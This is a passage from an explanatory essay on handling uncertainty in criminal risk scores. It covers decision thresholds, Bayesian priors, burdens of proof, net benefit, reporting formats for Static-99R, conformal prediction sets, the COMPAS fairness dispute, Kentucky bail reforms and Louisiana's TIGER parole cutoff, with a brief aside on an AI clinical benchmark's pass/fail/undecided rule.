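The value of better information also grows with the number of decisions it informs. Given the data on the original 74 men, learning category 7's true rate exactly would reduce the expected loss by only about 0.01 per man, if either kind of error counts as a loss of 1. No board would commission a follow-up study to decide one case, but across 1,000 men the study would do about as much good as preventing ten needless detentions.

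### Estimates that may be biased

Evidence of bias is a reason to adjust an estimate, but an interval that is symmetric around the estimate is not. In Zurich, the VRAG's published probabilities were mostly too high. A board with reason to expect the same locally should lower the 55% estimate before comparing it with any threshold.

In 2012 Nicholas Scurich and Richard John, then psychologists at the University of Southern California, proposed a Bayesian approach to the dispute about group rates and individual predictions. A court using Bayesian methods to make a commitment decision starts with a belief about the risk (the prior), updates it with the data, and compares the mean of the updated distribution with a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error would do.

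Suppose the board's prior is the 31% base rate for the whole VRAG group, and it gives this as much weight as data on 30 men. Adding the 41 reoffenders among 74 men gives

$$\frac{41 + 0.31 \times 30}{74 + 30} = 48\%$$

The man is now just below the 50% threshold. If the prior were worth only 10 men, the mean would be 53% and he would be above it. The supervision decision is much less sensitive to the prior's weight, because no weight on a prior of 31% could bring the mean below 20%.

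Duggan and Sarkar list the choice of prior among the difficulties of using Bayesian methods in court. In this example, two reasonable people could choose these priors and reach opposite decisions about detention. But as with the biopsy, both estimates are close to the threshold, so neither decision would be a large mistake.

### Burdens of proof

The law may require more than minimizing expected harm. Jellema describes commitment standards that combine two levels of certainty: a court must be sure "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person is "likely" to do serious harm. This could mean that the court must be sure of the facts that place the person in a risk category, such as their record and age, in which case the width of the category's interval makes no difference.

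The law professor Fredrick Vars offers another reading, in which the court must be confident that the *probability* is high enough. He takes "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean at least 90% confidence and "likely" to mean a risk of at least 50%. For one real instrument, he calculated that the predicted risk would have to be at least 65% to meet this standard.

The man in our example would not meet such a standard, because the chance that his category's true rate exceeds 50% is about 82%. If 43 of the 74 men had reoffended instead of 41, that chance would have been about 92%, and the board could have detained him. The board could also have detained him if the reoffending rate had stayed at 55% but the category had contained 740 men. Under this rule, whether a man is detained can depend on the size of a study done decades earlier in Ontario.

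By the earlier calculation, releasing him adds 0.10 to the expected harm. Jellema points out that uncertainty about a probability gives as much reason to revise it upwards as downwards, so resolving all of it in the man's favour needs a separate justification. One possible justification is that the state can pay for better studies and the man can't, so it is fair for him to benefit when the evidence is thin. If the concern is that needless detention is very harmful, it is simpler to raise $A$, which protects everyone, not only those whose category had few members.

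Slobogin calls the two-level standard a possible "sleight of hand", because a strict-sounding phrase can conceal a low required risk. He multiplies the two figures, so he reads 90% certainty of a 51% risk as requiring the state to show a risk of only about 45%. Vars's reading instead raises the required estimate above 50%, so a statute that sets both a level of certainty and a level of risk should specify which reading applies.

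### Net benefit and decision curves

So far the threshold has been applied to one man. To judge whether an instrument is worth using for a whole population, we can count its correct and incorrect flags and weight them by the same costs. The result is called net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people assessed and $t$ is the threshold. The fraction $t/(1-t)$, which equals $A/B$, is the weight given to each false positive. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero.

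The table gives net benefit per 1,000 men in the original VRAG group. The last column is for an authority that acts on every category whose published rate is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Act on everyone | Act on totals of 14 or more | Act on categories above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 234 | 109 | 238 |
| 20% | 138 | 100 | 182 |
| 50% | −379 | 52 | 52 |
| 75% | −1,757 | −78 | 16 |

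The instrument's benefit varies with the threshold and the cutoff, although its AUC is the same in every row. At the 20% threshold, using it properly is as good as supervising 182 future reoffenders in every 1,000 men and nobody else, which is 44 more than the equivalent figure for supervising everyone. At 10% the advantage is only 4, so scoring the men would hardly be worth the trouble. An authority that kept using the "High" cutoff of 14 to decide whom to supervise would do worse than if it supervised everyone, and with a 75% threshold it would do worse than if it supervised no one.

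A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for acting on everyone and on nobody. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006. It is useful when people disagree about how much harm each kind of error does, because they can see whether one policy is best at every threshold that anyone considers reasonable.

These figures overstate the VRAG's performance because they come from the group used to develop it. A curve based on new people would also reveal any poor calibration. Net benefit treats every true positive as equally valuable, so correctly predicting a threat counts as much as correctly predicting a murder unless the analyst weights them differently.

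### Rules that don't rely on one probability

All of this assumes that the decision-maker trusts the mean. Someone who trusts only the interval, or no probability at all, needs another rule.

Maximin means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. In its simplest form, it ignores probability. The worst result of supervising a man is needless supervision, a loss of 1, and the worst result of not supervising him is a violent offence, a loss of 4. Under maximin, the authority should therefore supervise him and everyone else, however small their risk.

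A less extreme version uses the worst *expected* loss within the interval. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker instead chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret over the interval. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen action and the loss from the action that would have been best if the true rate were known. The figures below are for the detention decision, with a loss of 1 for either error.

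| | Cost if the rate is 44% | Cost if the rate is 66% | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Release | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Both rules favour detention, as expected cost did. They can disagree when data are scarce. None of the 11 men in VRAG category 1 reoffended, and the interval for their reoffending rate runs from 0% to 26%. With a supervision threshold of 20%, the worst expected cost is 1.00 if the authority supervises a man in this category and 1.04 if it doesn't, so maximin favours supervising him even though his estimated risk by Mary's method is 4%.

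Maximin has some appeal when the worst outcome would be intolerable and nobody has a credible probability for it. But it compares the loss from supervision if nobody in the category reoffends with the loss from inaction if 26% do, and the category can't have both rates. It also leads to more cautious decisions as the data get scarcer, even if all the available data are reassuring.

Minimax regret avoids the mismatch by comparing actions at the same rate. For an interval from $L$ to $U$, this means acting when the midpoint $(L+U)/2$ is above the threshold. The midpoint for category 1 is 13%, so the authority would not supervise the man. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) uses maximum regret to evaluate how doctors choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment, including when they take an estimated probability as exact. He argues that neither classical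 statistical theory nor accuracy on test data is satisfactory for judging predictions meant for decisions, because both address the decision only indirectly.

Applying minimax regret to an interval has a weakness, because the result depends heavily on the interval's ends. A 99% interval has a different midpoint from a 95% interval, and the decision gives no reason to use one rather than the other. In small groups, the midpoint is also closer to 50% than the observed rate is. If the supervision threshold were 10%, the authority would supervise men in category 1 after all under this rule. Adding a new option can also reverse how the rule ranks two existing ones, even if nobody chooses the new option.

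An assessor might instead abstain whenever the interval includes the threshold. This is reasonable if the case goes to someone with better information, or if another test is available and worth doing. But a board must either detain a man or release him. If it sends him home because the evidence is unclear, it has chosen release, with an expected loss of 0.55 instead of 0.45. A burden of proof is a rule that sets in advance which option to take when the evidence is unclear.

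### Disagreement about the costs

People's judgments of how bad each outcome would be vary far more than estimates of the risk. In *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* (1993), Mossman and Kathleen Hart asked people whether it was worse to be attacked by a man with a knife or to spend a given time in a state psychiatric hospital. Jellema reports that the answers varied so much that an average would probably have been misleading. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), Monahan and Silver asked 26 judges how high a risk would justify short-term commitment, and the answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

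In *Constraints on Restraints* (2011), Scurich and John studied the straps and other devices that psychiatric hospitals use to immobilise patients. By rough estimates, these cause 50 to 150 deaths a year. US law generally requires "danger" before staff can use them but doesn't say how much, so Scurich and John asked former patients and practising clinicians how bad it is to restrain someone needlessly compared with failing to restrain someone who needs it. The median patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain, whereas the median clinician thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints.

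If we ignore the correct outcomes, the patients' threshold is 141/142, or 99%, and the clinicians' is 1/8, or 12.5%. An estimate of 55% with an interval of 44% to 66% lies entirely between the two thresholds, so it is too low for the patients to act on but high enough for the clinicians. A study ten times as large would narrow the interval but would not bring the two groups closer to agreement.

Scurich and John propose combining the two groups' views into one threshold, with a weight for each group. The result depends heavily on how the views are combined. With equal weights, averaging the two thresholds gives 56%, but averaging the cost ratios on a logarithmic scale gives 82%.

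Some critics altogether reject trading one person's liberty for other people's safety. A patient who accepts the risk of an unnecessary operation to reduce her risk of cancer bears both risks herself, but a man detained by a board is harmed to protect others. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whom Jellema quotes, point out that courts can discount the harm of punishing a guilty person because he deserves it, but that nobody deserves preventive detention. They write that even a correct decision to detain will "subordinate the welfare of the detained person to the public good".

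The formula can account for part of this objection. Counting the man's loss of liberty even when detention prevents a crime reduces $B$, which raises the threshold from 41% to 52% in Jellema's example. But changing the threshold doesn't address the objection that it is wrong to imprison one person for the safety of others.

Defenders can reply that every policy implies some trade-off between detaining people unnecessarily and failing to prevent harm. A board that detains men in category 7 but not category 6 is acting as if its threshold were between 44% and 55%, even if it never states one. A board that never detains anyone for future risk leaves victims to suffer harm that detention would have prevented. The critic can answer that a state is more responsible for harm it inflicts than for harm it fails to prevent, and that the formula ignores this distinction unless someone includes it when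 weighting the two kinds of error.

Judging decisions by their average results is also open to dispute. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word*, argues that statistical rules beat individual judgement because people evaluate the decisions only on average. An authority responsible for thousands of cases has good reason to care about average results. But a person appearing before a board has only one hearing, and may reasonably want the board to consider facts that no risk score captures, even if boards that do so make slightly more mistakes overall.

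A legislature can take these objections seriously and still use the calculation. It can first restrict detention to certain people, such as those already convicted of serious violence, and limit how long they can be held. The board still has to decide which men to detain within those limits, and a threshold would at least make it treat men with the same risk and likely harms alike.

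## How should the margin of error be reported?

A board can compare an estimate with its threshold only if it knows both the estimate and the margin of error, and it usually gets both from someone else's report. Evaluators can describe the same score in several ways, and the description affects how readers react.

### One score in five formats

Ellis, a fictional prisoner about to be released, scores 6 on Static-99R. His evaluator could use the tables in the 2021 workbook by Helmus and colleagues to write any of the following.

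| Format | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Label | Level IVb, "well above average risk" |
| Percentile | 94th percentile (95% interval 92 to 96) |
| Relative risk | 3.8 times the risk of a man who scores 2 |
| Absolute rate | 17.6% over five years (95% interval 15.8% to 19.6%) |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 men with this score, about 18 will face a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years, and about 82 will not |

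The verbal label for a risk level doesn't show how likely a new offence is. Level IVb covers every score from 6 upwards, so the five-year reoffending rates within it range from 17.6% to almost 49%. Helmus and colleagues warn that such labels carry biases and emotional associations, and they encourage evaluators to give the level's number instead of the label or alongside it.

The percentile compares Ellis with other men who have committed sexual offences. In the Canadian samples it is based on, 92.4% of the men scored lower than he did and 3.6% scored the same. Adding half of the ties to the 92.4% gives 94.2. The percentile doesn't show how often men like him reoffend, and it would stay the same if reoffending fell by half everywhere.

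Relative risk has a similar weakness, because 3.8 times a small risk may still be small. It also depends on whom the person is compared with. The workbook compares each man with someone who has the median score of 2, and its model assumes that each extra point multiplies the rate by the same factor. Ellis is four points above the median, so his ratio is $e^{0.332 \times 4} = 3.8$. The workbook's table gives no interval for this ratio, but the coefficient of 0.332 has a standard error of 0.022, which implies a range of about 3.2 to 4.5.

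The absolute rate is the only one of these four that a board can compare directly with a threshold. But it depends on the choice of norms and on the follow-up period. Ellis's estimate, for example, rises to 25.0% over ten years.

A natural frequency has the same gaps, but it does remind readers of the men who won't reoffend. Following the workbook's report template, the evaluator would add the interval by writing that out of 100 men with Ellis's score, between 16 and 20 would be charged or convicted. That sounds like a prediction about 100 actual men, and the range is too narrow for one. Even if the true rate were exactly 17.6%, the number would vary by chance from about 10 to 25. The report should make clear that the interval describes the rate among a very large number of such men.

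### Advice for Static-99R testimony

Helmus and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on the best format. They advise evaluators to develop a consistent template for each setting and to include all the formats in most settings. They also want the report to state that the scale leaves out some relevant risk factors, so a man's risk may be higher or lower than his score suggests.

A fixed template makes it harder for evaluators to choose whichever format suits their side. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015), the survey of 109 experts described earlier, found that those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting confidence intervals. If only defence experts mention the interval, a court may mistake it for a defence argument.

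Abbott (2011), in *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water*, made three recommendations:

- Choose the norms whose base rate best matches the known local rate, or use the routine norms if there is no local figure.
- Report estimates with and without an adjustment for age. For men of 40 or over, use the five-year rates and explain that risk falls by 2% to 4% with each year of age.
- Attach a confidence interval for the individual.

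The recommendation about local rates is sound, as the VRAG's inflated probabilities in Zurich showed. The recommendation about age is more debatable. Abbott thought the ten-year rates would overstate older men's risk, whereas Helmus and colleagues now publish 20-year projections because some legal questions concern lifetime risk. The period should match the legal question. An evaluator who adjusts for age must remember that Static-99R already has an age item. Evaluators should leave out the individual interval, because it relies on Cooke and Michie's formula, which doesn't work for yes-or-no outcomes.

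Abbott also objects to evaluators who raise an estimate on clinical grounds. He discusses a man with a score of 4 and a five-year estimate of 20.1%, in a place where the law requires a risk above 50%. Abbott asks which studies would justify an evaluator's testimony that sexual sadism and the strangling of victims add 30 percentage points to the man's risk. A court can't ask that question unless the report gives the unadjusted estimate separately.

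Donaldson, Abbott and Michie (2012), in *Problems with the Static-99R Prediction Estimates and Confidence Intervals*, objected to applying even the group's interval to one person. They argued that the published intervals are much too narrow because they assume, obviously wrongly, that everyone with the same score has the same risk. In their example, a group with an average risk of 60% has an interval of 52% to 67% if all its members have the same risk, but perhaps 40% to 80% if their risks differ. Widening the interval for this reason is a mistake if the men are a random sample. Imrey and Dawid's two imaginary populations showed that differences between people's risks don't make the group's rate any less certain when the average is the same.

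Their evidence on differences *between samples* is much stronger. The high-risk norms of the time combined six samples with base rates from 11.5% to 24.7%. When they applied each sample's base rate to men with a score of 6, the estimates ranged from 16.7% to 32.9%, but the interval they calculated for the combined group was only 23% to 30%. Some of this spread may be due to chance, since differences this large would arise about 7% of the time if all six samples had the same underlying rate. But an evaluator uses the table in a new place, where the rate might be anywhere in the wider range.

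Donaldson and colleagues also argued that the developers' high-risk estimates were too high, because the developers had calculated the effect of each extra point from all the samples rather than the high-risk ones alone. For a score of 6, the workbook then in use gave 31.2%, with an interval of 27.2% to 35.5%. Donaldson and colleagues calculated 26.1%. The 2021 workbook, which uses a different set of samples, gives 25.7%, which is below the old interval. A reader in 2012 could not have told from that interval that the estimate might change so much.

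Local populations can also differ from the norms. *How Well Does the Static-99R Work with Australian Aboriginal Men*, from the Association for the Treatment and Prevention of Sexual Abuse, describes a study in which the routine norms predicted 1.32 times the actual number of reoffenders among Aboriginal men and 1.14 times the actual number among other men. Chance could explain both gaps. But if the 1.32 ratio were accurate and held at Ellis's score of 6, the reoffending rate for Aboriginal men with that score would be about 13%, which is also outside the published interval.

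Donaldson and colleagues found it hard to imagine such an estimate having substantial value for an individual. DeClue and Zavodny advised giving no number, but readers will then supply their own. According to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, 75% to 80% of laypeople believe that sexual offenders will reoffend, but the average rate in studies is about 11.5%. A court that hears no number may therefore assume a risk several times higher than Ellis's 17.6%.

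### How people read the formats

Giving people the number may not correct this. The same summary describes an experiment by Jorge Varela and colleagues with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. Each read a short explanation of Static-99R and a description of an offender with a score of 1 or 6. The researchers described his risk in one of three ways.

| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
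| Label | "Low" | "High" |
| Relative risk | Three-fourths the rate of the typical sex offender | 2.91 times that rate |
| Five-year rate | 9.4% | 31.2% |

With labels, people rated the high-scoring man as significantly more dangerous than the low-scoring one. With relative risks the difference was small, and with five-year rates there was almost none. People rated the man with a score of 6 as more dangerous when they read the label than when they read either kind of number. Whatever they had read, 95% of the participants thought the offender would commit a new sexual offence within five years. Among those who read that the man's rate was three-fourths of the typical rate, almost 80% said he was *more* likely to reoffend than other offenders.

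The six groups had only about 35 people each, so the experiment could have missed modest effects of the numbers. The participants may have had trouble with percentages, or expected such high rates that 9.4% and 31.2% both seemed unimportant. The contrast would have been even smaller with the routine norms, which gave 3.8% and 14.7% at that time.

Labels helped people tell the two men apart, but this doesn't show that labels are better, because a reader can know which man is riskier without knowing how risky he is. Clinicians also tend to prefer formats without numbers, and according to Palo Alto University's summary, a label can imply a recommended course of action.

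None of the messages in this experiment included an interval, so the experiment can't show whether an interval changes decisions or makes people trust an estimate less. But if a rate of 31.2% made almost the same impression as 9.4%, a margin of two points on either side of 17.6% probably won't matter much to jurors. Learning the average rate first is more likely to help them. The workbook's template does this by stating that in routine samples, 5 to 15 out of 100 men of mixed risk levels face a new charge or conviction within five years.

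Helmus and colleagues report that readers best distinguish between people at different levels of risk when they see all the formats together, and that graphs seem to help somewhat. They also report that labels and relative risks tend to make people seem most dangerous, while absolute rates tend to make them seem least dangerous. Varela's participants reacted strongly only to the label. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, a follow-up to Varela's experiment, found that perceptions of risk also depended partly on the reader's personality.

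### Prediction sets

Another way to report uncertainty is to list every outcome that the data can't rule out. Conformal prediction does this and guarantees that the list will leave out the actual outcome no more often than a rate the user sets in advance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the list is typically "will offend", "will not offend" or both.

Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021), in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, tried this with data on 102,555 people who began probation in a large urban area between 2009 and 2013. They used three outcomes over two years: no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, and an arrest for a violent crime. The method has four steps:

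1. Train a model on half of the people, so that it can estimate the probability of each outcome for anyone.
2. For each person in the other half, score the outcome that actually happened. An outcome's score is its own estimated probability plus those of all the less likely outcomes, so the likeliest outcome always scores 1.
3. Find the cutoff that the required share of these scores reach. For a guarantee of 95% it was 0.26, and for 70% it was 0.60.
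4. For a new person, list every outcome whose score reaches the cutoff.

For example, the model gave one person a 60% chance of no arrest, a 24% chance of a nonviolent arrest and a 15% chance of a violent one (rounded). The scores were 1.00, 0.40 and 0.15, respectively. At the 70% level, the list contains only "no arrest". At the 95% level, it also contains "nonviolent arrest" but not "violent arrest".

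| Likeliest outcome | One outcome listed (70% level) | One outcome listed (95% level) | All three listed (95% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 84% | 0% | 20% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 72% | 0% | 37% |
| Violent arrest | 62% | 0% | 49% |

At the 95% level, nobody got a list with only one outcome, and about a third of the people got all three, which tells a probation officer nothing. This is a fair picture of how little the model knew. When it had to name a single outcome, it was wrong for 19% of the people it expected to avoid arrest and for 69% of those it expected to be arrested for violence. (The second figure is so high partly because the researchers had told the model that missing a violent person was much worse than a false alarm.)

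The guarantee is an average over everyone. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people are low-risk and their lists are right 98% of the time, while the lists for the other 100 are right only 68% of the time. In total, 882 + 68 = 950 lists are right, so the method meets the 95% guarantee even though it is much less reliable for the high-risk group. Kuchibhotla and Berk therefore tested a version with a separate cutoff for each forecast, which makes the guarantee hold within each row of the table. But 73% of the people in the bottom row then got a list of all three outcomes. A guarantee for every combination of age, sex and criminal record is generally impossible with limited data.

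The guarantee assumes that a new person is effectively another random draw from the same population. Kuchibhotla and Berk argue that this was reasonable for their data because laws and procedures had changed little during the years the data covered. If policing changes, or another city adopts the tool, the guarantee no longer applies.

A prediction set also leaves out information a decision-maker needs. As with Hanson and Howard's individual intervals, a set that is right 95% of the time for similar men has to include both outcomes whether their risk is 10% or 55%, but a board with a 20% threshold for supervision should treat those risks differently. Prediction sets are better used alongside probabilities, to show when a single forecast would be misleading.

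### Pass, fail or undecided

When a report compares a result with a fixed standard, it can include "undecided" as a possible verdict. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, did this for AI language models. His benchmark, or standard set of test questions, covers Australian clinical policy, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines each group should receive. The rule uses the 95% interval around the leading model's score:

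- If the whole interval is below the bar, models fail.
- If the whole interval is above the bar, models pass.
- If the interval crosses the bar, the verdict is undecided and the test needs more questions.

The bar is 95%. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. Simply comparing 92.7% with 95% would have failed the model, but the rule returns "undecided". With 137 questions, a model passes with at least 136 correct answers and fails with 125 or fewer. Epstein estimates that it would take about 350 questions to show that GPT-6 Astra Pro falls short if it kept scoring 92.7%.

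The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions, and Epstein describes several other ways the verdict could be wrong. He wrote all the answers himself, and independent reviewers haven't yet checked them. One answer was out of date, and correcting it raised the leader's score from 126 to 127. If two of the answers he counted as correct turned out to be wrong, the interval would become 85.3% to 94.9% and the verdict would change to "fail". The leader is the best of 28 models, so its score is more likely than the others to be high by luck. He also set no maximum number of questions, and each time he adds some and checks again, he increases the chance that the interval clears the threshold by luck.

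Epstein also warns readers that he raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing an earlier set of results, because he thought one error in ten was too many for rules about subsidies, bills and vaccines. He points out that this made it easier for models to fail, and that a "fail" verdict would have meant continuing his project. The change doesn't affect the current verdict, since the interval includes both 90% and 95%. But with 125 correct answers, the verdict would have been "undecided" under the old threshold and "fail" under the new one. He says that a standard for regulators would need a threshold set before anyone knows the results.

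Epstein can resolve an undecided verdict by writing more questions, but a parole board usually can't wait for more data, so it has to rely on a burden of proof.

### A checklist for reports

A report on Ellis should state:

- The outcome and the period, which here are a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years of release.
- The group behind the estimate, and why it suits Ellis. If a local reoffending rate is available, the report should compare it with the group's.
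- The size and date of that group. The routine norms cover 7,244 men in 12 samples, 483 of whom reoffended. The table dates from 2021, but eight of the samples consist of men released between 1976 and 2005. *Static-99R Coding Rules* encourages evaluators to check that they are using the latest edition.
- The estimate and its interval, next to the average. Ellis's estimate is 17.6%, with an interval of 15.8% to 19.6% for the group's long-run rate, and about 7% of the whole group reoffended.
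- Any adjustment the evaluator made, with the unadjusted figure and the evidence for changing it.
- The sources of error that the interval doesn't cover, including scoring mistakes, undetected offences, the choice of norms and differences between the samples and the local population.
- The decision threshold, who set it and when, and whether the interval crosses it under each set of norms that could reasonably apply. If the threshold for supervision is 20%, Ellis's interval is entirely below it under the routine norms and entirely above it (21.5% to 30.3%) under the high-risk norms. Neither interval crosses the threshold, but they lead to opposite decisions, so the evaluator has to justify the choice of norms.

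## Should a risk score decide detention, sentence or parole?

Even if a report on Ellis covers everything on this checklist, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give his score. A judge or parole board can treat it as one piece of evidence among several, or a legislature can make it decisive. Critics object to both uses, but some of their objections are much stronger when nobody can overrule the score.

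### Judging one person by other people's records

Many people find it unfair to decide what happens to a defendant using a risk score, because the score is based on how other people behaved. Defenders of risk scores reply that every prediction is based on other people's behavior. A judge who releases a defendant because he has a job and a supportive family is relying on what she has seen of other defendants like him, although she hasn't compiled statistics on them.

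The objection is more persuasive when it is about which facts should count. A sentence is partly a response to what the offender did, and some facts that raise his risk make him less blameworthy. Most instruments give young offenders higher scores, for example, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. So even an accurate score can be a poor guide to sentence length. Parole depends more on what the prisoner is likely to do, but a score may count his age at first arrest and his earlier convictions, which he can't change however well he behaves in prison.

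### False alarms

Many of the people a risk score flags do not go on to do what it predicts. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, studied COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. They compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Of those flagged as likely to reoffend, 61% did. That figure includes misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Of those flagged as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% did.

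Even the 61% is probably too high. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a mistake with a cutoff date had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. If the score separated people who reoffended from those who didn't equally well in the corrected data, about 52% of the flagged people would have reoffended.

On these figures, a court that detained everyone flagged for violence would detain four harmless people for each violent one. By the threshold formula, a 20% risk justifies detention only if releasing a violent person is at least four times as bad as detaining a harmless one. Defenders can fairly reply that a judge without the score would probably make more mistakes, but this doesn't make a 20% risk high enough for detention. It may be high enough to require regular meetings with a supervising officer.

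### Race and COMPAS

ProPublica's best-known finding was that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a flag, as it did in ProPublica's analysis.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
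| Non-reoffenders who were flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders who were not flagged | 28% | 48% |

A Black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to have a flag. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Northpointe answered that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both races, since about 60% of flagged people reoffended in each. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica in a journal of the federal courts, also argued that the newsroom had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. In its response to the company, ProPublica agreed that the 60% figure was the same for both races but stood by the difference in errors. (Barenstein's correction barely changes the error rates.)

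Both sides' figures were correct. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Suppose a score gives everyone in two groups of 1,000 people each a risk of either 20% or 60%, and both figures are exactly right in each group. The higher score goes to 500 people in group A and 750 in group B, and a court flags all of them.

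| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 500 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 450 of 750 (60%) |
| Flagged among non-reoffenders | 200 of 600 (33%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Missed among reoffenders | 100 of 400 (25%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but an innocent member of group B is nearly twice as likely to be flagged. The court could equalise the rates by ignoring some of group B's flags, but then it would treat two people with the same 60% risk differently because of their group.

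The general relation comes from counting the false positives in two ways. If $p$ is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value,

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

For white defendants this gives 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23%. Using the Black defendants' base rate and keeping the last two factors the same gives 1.06 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 38%. So there would still be a large gap if a flag were equally likely to be right for both races and caught the same share of reoffenders in each. The rest of the gap, from 38% to 45%, arises mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders (72%, compared with 52% of the white ones).

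If a needless detention is equally harmful whatever the person's race, the earlier argument about harms supports a single risk threshold for everyone. But this defence of Northpointe's position assumes that arrests and charges, the outcomes COMPAS was tested against, are the ones that matter, and they are not the same as crimes. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people, but police arrest them more often because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. To the extent that this is true, the 51% base rate partly reflects policing. A score calibrated to arrests would then overstate Black defendants' risk compared with white defendants', and nobody could detect the error from arrest records alone.

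Predicting only violent crime would probably reduce this problem, because arrests for violence depend less on where police patrol. But COMPAS's false alarms were worst when it predicted violent crime.

### What happened when courts adopted scores

However accurate or biased a risk score is, it has little effect if judges ignore it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson used data from more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to study how judges responded to risk scores. In 2011 the state began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

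Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. The change then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions. Supporters had hoped detention would fall substantially without harming public safety, and critics had feared wider racial gaps, but neither happened.

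Letting judges depart from the score may create racial disparities. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. That leniency was a mistake if the only goal is to prevent crime, but it may have been right if a sentence should also reflect blame.

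### Louisiana's parole cutoff

Louisiana law binds the state's parole board to a risk score, an approach that could appeal to someone who thinks judges waste good predictions. In 2025 ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News described the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment, and he had a clean disciplinary record as his parole hearing approached. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible for parole because a computerised score called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk.

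The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) allows the parole board to grant parole only to people with a "low-risk level designation" from a validated instrument approved by the head of the corrections department. Before this law, a low rating was one of the conditions for parole by majority vote, and prisoners with higher ratings generally needed a unanimous vote. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some would not be eligible for parole anyway. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state automatically excludes so many prisoners from parole because of a risk score.

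Researchers at Louisiana State University and the corrections department designed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to help prisons decide who needed counselling, treatment or job training. A reasonable ranking is enough for that purpose, and someone who gets an unnecessary class loses little. But a rule that denies parole needs accurate probabilities and a defensible threshold. The law sets no maximum probability for "low" risk and makes no allowance for error near that limit.

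Most of the factors in TIGER concern a prisoner's past, such as his crimes, work history and age at first arrest. Earlier parole violations count heavily, and Alexander had once violated his parole, after a 1994 drug conviction, by drinking and breaking a curfew. Nothing he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself can lower his score. ProPublica's list of the factors doesn't include eyesight or disability either, although these seem more relevant to what a 70-year-old is likely to do next than a curfew he broke decades ago.

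Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that too many unrealistic applications were keeping the board from the prisoners who most deserved release, although the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. A better defence is that fixed rules treat people with the same score alike, and that boards often make predictions worse when they use their own judgement to adjust a score. Albright's results also show that discretion can be unfair.

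None of this justifies cancelling the hearing, which is a fairly cheap way to get information that might change the board's decision. According to ProPublica, a state prison place costs about $37,000 a year and parole supervision about $2,200, so holding Alexander for his remaining five years would cost roughly $174,000 more than supervising him. The state could keep most of the consistency by treating a moderate rating as a presumption against parole and requiring the board to explain any exception.

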